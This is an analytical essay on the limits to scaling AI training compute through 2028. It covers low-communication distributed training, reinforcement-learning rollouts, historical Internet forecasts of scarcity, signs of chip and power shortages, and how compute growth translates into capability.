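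Waiting too long between exchanges among machines can make the model worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compared small language models by perplexity, a measure of prediction error. With two machines, perplexity was 34.1 for standard training, 35.4 with an exchange every 128 steps and 36.4 with one every 512. With four machines, exchanging every 128 steps gave slightly lower perplexity than standard training, so some of these differences are probably noise.

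DiLoCo sends its updates in bursts, and every site has to wait for the slowest. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) spreads out the traffic by sending one fragment of the model at a time while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, removes the wait by having a central program combine whichever updates have arrived. The other sites catch up later.

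This matters because chips fail. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million has a failure every 26 seconds. In simulations of such a cluster, Decoupled DiLoCo did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training, even when the latter could continue without the failed chips. Google's announcement, Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, gives 27% for conventional training, which matches the paper's figure for a system that can't continue without the failed chips. A model with 5 billion parameters scored about the same on text tests with either method.

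Douillard also reports a real test in which the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions. The links carried only 2 to 5 billion bits per second, about a ten-thousandth of the capacity of the switch in Epoch AI's example. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation.

The sites may not even need identical copies of the model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies differ slightly and reports results comparable to DiLoCo's. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated the fibre and found that a tiny model needed only 5 bits per value instead of 16, and could miss 2% of the exchanges. Sending fewer bits tripled the rate of updates, while tolerating outages added just 6%. But a few bits set the scale for whole blocks of values, and an error rate of one in a million on those bits ended a test run of a small language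 model.

All of these models are small. The 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, around 17,000 times less than Grok 4. Decoupled DiLoCo matched conventional training at every size the team tried, up to 9 billion parameters, and the team argues that it improves relative to conventional training as models grow. This is encouraging, but a loss of quality too small to notice at this scale could be expensive in a run costing billions.

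These methods also relax the requirements only for links between sites. Epoch AI's latency cap assumes that every batch starts from fully updated parameters, which DiLoCo does not require. Within each site, the layers still run in sequence, so the chips there need links just as fast as before.

### What reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning, much of the work is generating attempts at problems, and chips working on separate attempts don't need to communicate. A developer can therefore spread them over distant sites, which send back finished attempts and occasionally receive new parameters. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes up a few hundred kilobytes. Sending the parameters of a trillion-parameter model, at half a byte each, takes 40 seconds over a link of 100 billion bits per second. That is fast enough for an update every half hour, though much too slow for every batch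 of ordinary training.

Generating the attempts adds another delay, because a model writes one token at a time. At 50 tokens per second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes. If every update had to wait for attempts of that length, a nine-month run would fit about 12,000 updates, compared with 233 million batches in Epoch AI's calculation. Adding chips would increase the number of attempts per update but not the number of updates.

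Developers can avoid the wait by letting training continue on attempts from a slightly older version of the model. Like Decoupled DiLoCo, this keeps the chips busy, but the model learns from stale results. This drawback probably grows as tasks get longer, since training may change the model considerably while an agent finishes a day's work.

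## What separated the limits that held from those that did not

No publicly known training run has yet hit the limit set by delays between chips, so it is the least tested of the ten limits in the table below. A *stock* is a fixed amount, and a *flow* is a supply that arrives every year and can grow. Lead times refer to the remedy that people used or are counting on, and doubling times refer to demand.

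| Case | What was scarce | Did anyone measure use? | Lead time / doubling time | Substitute | Who had to act | Forecaster's interest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of 1986 | Line capacity (flow) | Yes, operators | Months / unclear | Software that slows down | Programmers, then owners of computers | Ran a crowded network | Collapse, then repair |
| Collapse forecast for 1996 | Line capacity and nine other things | Barely | Months / 4 months | Another provider | Each provider | Wrote a column | Outages, no collapse |
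| Internet addresses | Addresses (stock) | Yes, exactly | 2 years for smaller blocks, 28 for IPv6 / about 1 year | Sharing and buying | Each network; for IPv6, all of them | Little | Ran out, growth continued |
| Traffic floods | Lines (flow) | Carriers did, in secret | About 2 years / 1 year | Better equipment on old fibre | Carriers | Sold bandwidth or shares | Glut |
| Electricity in 1999 | Power stations (flow) | Only the critics | 3–4 years / 5 years as forecast | Efficiency | Makers and operators of computers | Coal industry | Nowhere near half the grid |
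| AI spending | Investors' money (flow) | Partly, in accounts | 1–5 years / 16 months | Debt and renting | Lenders, shareholders | Paid research | Growth continues on borrowed money |
| AI text | Human writing (slow-growing stock) | Less since 2025 | Months / 1 year | Repeated and synthetic text | Each developer | Paid research | No clear shortage yet |
| AI power | Plants and connections (flow) | Partly, by satellite | 1.5–10 years / 10 months | Gas on site, several sites | Utilities, regulators, neighbours | Mixed | Delays, higher costs |
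| AI chips | Chips and memory (flow) | Yes, from sales | 2–5 years / 9 months | Memory meant for phones | TSMC and three memory makers | Paid research | Higher prices |
| Delays between chips | Time | Only by developers | Years / 6 months | Exchanging results less often | Chip designers, researchers | Paid research | Not reached |

Measurement comes closest to separating the good Internet forecasts from the bad ones. Nagle had watched his own network fail, the registries counted every address, and both warned of real problems. Outsiders couldn't check the traffic claims, and the electricity estimate rested on guesses until critics measured the machines. Odlyzko blamed secrecy for keeping the 100-day myth alive, and noted that the few programmes for sharing traffic data had not visibly harmed their participants. Outsiders can measure only some of what matters for AI. Satellite images show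 data centres and company accounts show chip sales, but the biggest developers now say little about how much text and computation they use.

A long lead time limits growth only if nobody finds a faster workaround, so comparing lead time with doubling time is a less reliable way to tell which limits will hold than you might expect. The Internet kept growing in 1995 and 1996, when traffic doubled about as fast as anyone could add lines, and it kept growing during the 28 years IPv6 took to reach half of Google's users.

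A forecaster's stake in the outcome is a poor guide to whether the forecast is right. The worst Internet figures, for traffic and electricity use, came from people with something to sell, but almost everyone with good data on AI has some stake in it. For example, Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which argues that scaling can continue to 2030. Readers still have to check the report's arithmetic on its merits.

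### Lessons, and the cases that break them

The most obvious lesson is to ask how a predicted failure would happen, which Nagle could explain in detail and Metcalfe couldn't. Knowing the mechanism helps forecasters decide what to watch for, but it's a poor guide to when the failure will happen. The forecast that mid-sized address blocks would run out had a clear mechanism and good data, but a change of rules kept it from coming true. The limit from delays between chips has the most detailed mechanism of all, yet one uncertain assumption moves its date by almost nine years.

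The easiest test is to compound the growth rate. This would have refuted both the 100-day doubling and the claim about half the grid. For AI, Epoch AI finds that the cost of training a leading model grows 3.5x a year. If a leading model cost $500 million to train in 2025, one would cost about $21 billion in 2028 and $39 trillion in 2034, a large share of the world's output. The trend therefore has to break before the mid-2030s, but the figure for 2028 isn't absurd. Compounding can't show that a system is safe, because networks in 1986 could collapse even with most of their capacity idle.

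A shortage usually moves to another input once someone relieves it. In AI chips, the shortage moved from packaging towards memory, and on the Internet it moved from long-distance lines to the lines into people's homes. The 1999 electricity forecast is an exception because there was no shortage.

Prices usually rise before a shortage causes failures, as they did for addresses, memory and rented chips. Prices gave no such warning before the congestion collapse of 1986, or before some routers ran out of memory in 2014, because nobody charged senders for each packet or networks for each entry in the routing table. Sudden failures are most likely where people can use up a scarce resource for free. Most AI inputs have a price, but users on flat-fee subscriptions don't see it, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers have had outages as well as usage limits.

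In 2008 Huston forecast a single date and was right almost to the month. He had a fixed stock, an exact count of it and a short horizon. None of the AI limits combines all three, so his success is little reason to give a single date for any of them.

The last lesson is to expect trouble where no single buyer can pay for the repair. IPv6 is a good example, since a company that adopted it early got little in return. The 1986 repair needed new code on computers all over the network, and nobody paid for the whole job, but each computer with the new code wasted fewer of its own packets. So it matters less how many people have to act than whether each of them gains by acting. Power is the AI limit most like IPv6, because an AI developer can buy its own text, chips and gas turbines but can't secure a regional power line or a town's consent that way.

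### Objections to reasoning from ten cases

Ten cases chosen with hindsight are weak evidence. In *reference-class forecasting*, which grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a forecaster starts with how often similar cases turned out a certain way, then adjusts for the details of the new case. One of the five Internet cases was a collapse. If you began with no view about the true rate of collapse, that result would give you a 90% interval of 6% to 58%.

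It's also unclear which past cases AI should be compared with. Most of the feared limits on the Internet were overcome, but very few technologies have kept growing 4x a year for long. *AI in 2030* uses the trend in training computation as its baseline. That computation has grown 4 to 5x a year since 2010, and the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, didn't change the rate. In 2020, a forecaster could have predicted the size of 2024's largest training run fairly accurately by extrapolating the trend. This is a reasonable argument for the next two years, but it gets weaker as training runs become more expensive.

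The record is also biased, because failed predictions are better remembered than correct ones. Metcalfe drank his column in front of an audience after his prediction failed, and there is no similar story about Nagle's correct one. A success rate calculated from famous cases will therefore make warnings look less reliable than they are. It is safer to use these cases to decide what to ask about a forecast than to estimate how likely it is to be right.

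Warnings can also prompt the repairs that make them false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, calls a prediction *weakly reflexive* if announcing it changes the probability of the predicted event, and *strongly reflexive* if announcing it is enough to change whether the prediction comes true. The outcome of a strongly reflexive prediction is not evidence for or against the theory behind it.

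For the weak kind, Kopec imagines three voters, A, B and C, who each toss a coin to choose between two candidates. An analyst has a theory that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. If the voters don't hear the prediction, X wins with probability 3/4 if the theory is true and 1/4 if it is false, so a win for X favours the theory by 3 to 1. If hearing the prediction persuades B to vote for X, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and a win favours the theory by only 2 to 1. In Kopec's other examples, the ratio rises to 4 or falls to 3/4. At 3/4, a correct prediction counts against the theory.

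Likewise, the absence of a shortage is weaker evidence against a forecaster's theory if the warning led builders to prevent shortages. Suppose a shortage would follow 80% of the time if the theory were right and 20% of the time if it were wrong. If nobody heard the warning and no shortage came, that would count 4 to 1 against the theory. But if the warning led builders to prevent three quarters of all shortages, the chance of no shortage would be 80% if the theory were right and 95% if it were wrong. The absence of a shortage would then count less than 1.2 to 1 against the theory.

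Any failed forecast could be excused by saying that the warning led someone to fix the problem, so the forecaster should have to name the fix. Solensky could point to the engineers who heard his warning about address blocks and later abolished the old block sizes. Metcalfe could say only that the Internet had been lucky. The claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days had the opposite problem, because people believed it and built far too much network capacity.

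The strongest objection is that AI computation is growing faster than Internet traffic did and costs far more. During the fibre boom, companies spent about $35 billion in two years laying cable around the world. Spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output, according to Epoch AI. The total cost of carrying Internet traffic stayed about flat while traffic grew 50% a year, but the cost of training a leading model is growing about 3.5x a year.

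Several Internet limits gave way because the fixes took little effort or money, such as a few lines of code or a home router that customers bought themselves. The methods for checking a forecast also apply to AI, but the Internet's record of overcoming limits is not a reason to expect the same of AI.

### Will training runs keep growing 4x a year through 2028?

Grok 4, released in July 2025, is still the largest training run on record, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth of 4x a year from there would bring the largest run to 6.4 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028, a 128-fold increase. But Grok 4 was well above the trend when it came out, and the old trend line reaches only about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028. Two people could therefore agree on the size of the largest run in 2028 and still disagree about whether growth had continued, if one measured from Grok 4 and the other from the trend line.

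Growth in the largest run is the product of four factors: spending, performance per dollar, the share of chips that the run gets, and its length. At recent rates,

1.7 × 1.49 × 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 5

The factor for the share of chips is simply what is left after the other three, so it is the least certain.

| Source of growth | Factor a year | Room left | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.7x | As much as lenders allow | 1–3 years for large sites |
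| Performance per dollar | 1.49x | At least 50x in theory | A year or more for a new chip |
| Share of chips | About 1.4x | Perhaps 3x inside a developer | Almost none |
| Length of run | 1.4x | Up to 4.5x | None |

Spending could slow first. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. If the 2027 total is barely over $1 trillion, growth would be 1.3x rather than 1.7x. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck. It arrives at a total of nearly $7 trillion by combining a McKinsey projection of 156 GW by 2030 with an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of data centres can cost $50 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a gigawatt at $38 billion, which would still bring the total for 156 GW to about $6 trillion.

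So far, lenders have been willing to finance AI chips and data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's chips for Anthropic to lease, and lent another $15.2 billion to build five data centres. Anthropic had announced the underlying plan when its sales were below $9 billion a year. Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest part of the chip debt, which Broadcom has promised to support if Anthropic stops paying, and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom hasn't promised to support. These deals are good evidence that money isn't the immediate limit, but weaker evidence that investors trust AI companies, because suppliers carry much of the risk. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would both lose a big customer and owe up to $29 billion.

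Performance per dollar should keep improving, though unevenly. It was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A year between chip generations could therefore look like a slowdown.

Developers can also give the final run more of the chips they already have. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that such runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Raising the share from 10% to 30% would triple the computation for the final run, enough for 1.4x annual growth for a little over three years. But an Anthropic researcher cited in Transformer's *Where have the really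 big AI models gone?* considers the experiments essential before a company commits to a long, expensive run.

The evidence on run length is contradictory. Epoch AI expected runs to reach their useful maximum of nine months around 2027. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* instead projects that they will reach a full year around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. *AI in 2030* mentions recent reports that leading runs have settled at about two months. If those reports are right, longer runs have stopped adding to growth, but developers could still make a one-time extension to nine months.

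The sites now under construction would be just about enough for a run of 6.4 × 10^28 FLOP. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Under the same assumptions as for Colossus 2, it would need a little over eight months to complete the run. A run started that January would finish in September, and a four-month delay would push it into 2029. A developer could also spread the run over several sites, and would need about 5 million H100-equivalents to finish in six months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025, after growing 17-fold in two years. Even if OpenAI's total only triples each year, it will reach about 16 million at the end of 2027, and the run would use about a third of them.

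Chips, and especially memory, are the most likely limit through 2028. Adding much factory capacity takes at least two years, so orders that companies have already placed will largely decide the supply for 2028. Power is the second most likely limit. Developers can split a training run between sites so that no single site has to supply all the power, but the run still needs as many chips. Epoch AI ranked power first in 2024, before the memory shortage and before Google had shown how well distant sites could train one model.

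Money is third, though lenders can change their minds in a week. Text is fourth. A run of 6.4 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 460 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule and 1,600 trillion at Nesov's ratio, so developers would have to repeat text or generate more. Delays between chips come last because even the lower cap is about 100 times the size of this run.

A reasonable central forecast is that the largest training run grows 3.5x a year from Grok 4, reaching about 4 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028. An 80% range would be 2.5x to 5x a year, or 1.2 × 10^28 to 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP. At the bottom of the range, chips keep getting better and more numerous, but developers don't lengthen their largest runs or give them a larger share of the chips. At the top, chip performance, chip numbers, run length and the share of chips used all keep growing. This implies roughly a one in three chance that growth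 from Grok 4 averages at least 4x a year, and about a 70% chance that the largest run is on or above the old trend line.

The forecast is below 4x partly because developers may not want such a large run. Epoch AI (2025) reported that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5, and Transformer notes that testers didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models. A political decision to slow down would lower the forecast further. If a spending slump held growth to 1.3x, and developers neither trained for longer nor gave the largest run a bigger share of their computing, that run would reach only about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, well below the forecast range.

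### Signs of a shortage

The 2.5x growth in new chips equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar, so the total can't show whether chip production or money is limiting it. Prices can help tell which, because chips get more expensive if factories can't keep up and go unsold if buyers run out of money. In 2026, rental prices rose while new and better chips arrived, which suggests that factories were the limit.

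| What is holding growth back | Rental price of working chips | Chips waiting to be installed | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips or memory | Rises | Few | Later delivery dates, dearer memory |
| Power | Rises | Many | Higher premiums for land with a grid connection |
| Money | Falls | Few, because buyers cancel orders | Higher interest on AI debt |
| Developers' own choice | Falls | Few | Earlier delivery dates, spare power |

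Idle chips may be the most useful sign because they help distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of places to plug them in. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but only 12 to 16 million were running. The rest were mostly on their way to being installed, though their number is uncertain because Nvidia may record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it took weeks. This suggests that buildings and power weren't the main problem, at least for CoreWeave. If the wait grows to six months across the industry, power has probably become the limit.

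Deposits on turbines and transformers are a better sign of demand than the queue for grid connections, because buyers lose money if they cancel.

Delivery dates are most informative when they change. If several developers delay their 2028 sites by six months in the same quarter and all blame the same component, that component is probably the binding limit. A single late data centre could have many other causes. Interest rates give a similar warning about financing. The gap of 2.75 percentage points between the rates on the two parts of Anthropic's chip debt reflects Broadcom's support and the order in which lenders get paid. If that gap doubled on the next such deal, AI developers would soon find it harder to borrow on their own credit.

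### From computation to capability

Even a forecast that got all this right wouldn't be enough to predict how good the models will be. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI cites an R² of 0.45 between training computation and scores on a test of advanced science questions, which means that differences in training computation account for less than half of the variation in models' scores.

Much of the rest comes from better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that these make training about 3.5x more efficient each year. They measure capability by the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In their model,

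growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training computation + growth of efficiency)

where growth is logarithmic, so that 4x a year counts as ln 4, and γ is a constant.

If the growth of computation falls from 4x a year to 2.5x while algorithms keep improving 3.5x a year, the time horizon grows 18% more slowly, and its doubling time rises from seven months to about eight and a half.

Whitfill and colleagues expect a larger effect, because researchers need computation for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If experiments grow more slowly, so does efficiency, and the whole growth rate falls by a third, so a doubling takes between ten and eleven months. They tested one part of their model on two families of AI models whose members differ mainly in training computation. They found roughly the steady relationship they expected, with some levelling off at the top, but they don't consider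 this decisive.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to expect computation and algorithms to slow together. It attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it could reconstruct at the scale of 2023 to two changes: the switch from an older design to Transformers, and the Chinchilla team's better balance between the amount of training text and model size. Both improve efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones. Developers who can't afford larger runs would therefore also miss some of the benefit of new ideas.

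AI capability has recently improved faster without a matching jump in training computation. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen 14 points a year since the first *reasoning models* came out in September 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. Reasoning models do use more computation when they answer.

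More recent evidence challenges the model of Whitfill and colleagues, which assumes that experiments, not researchers' labour, limit algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, AI could not speed up its own development by doing more of the research. METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measure, has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Globaia, a website that summarised the findings, METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026. That figure is very uncertain, and including other companies' models lowers the speedup from 2x to 1.4x. Even so, the speedup makes the 2025 paper's dates for month-long tasks, 2033 with a slowdown and 2029 without one, look too late.

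If AI keeps contributing to research at this rate, a chip shortage could slow training runs a lot but the models' progress only a little. Developers would still need chips to run the finished models, so the shortage might have a greater effect on how many people could afford to use them.
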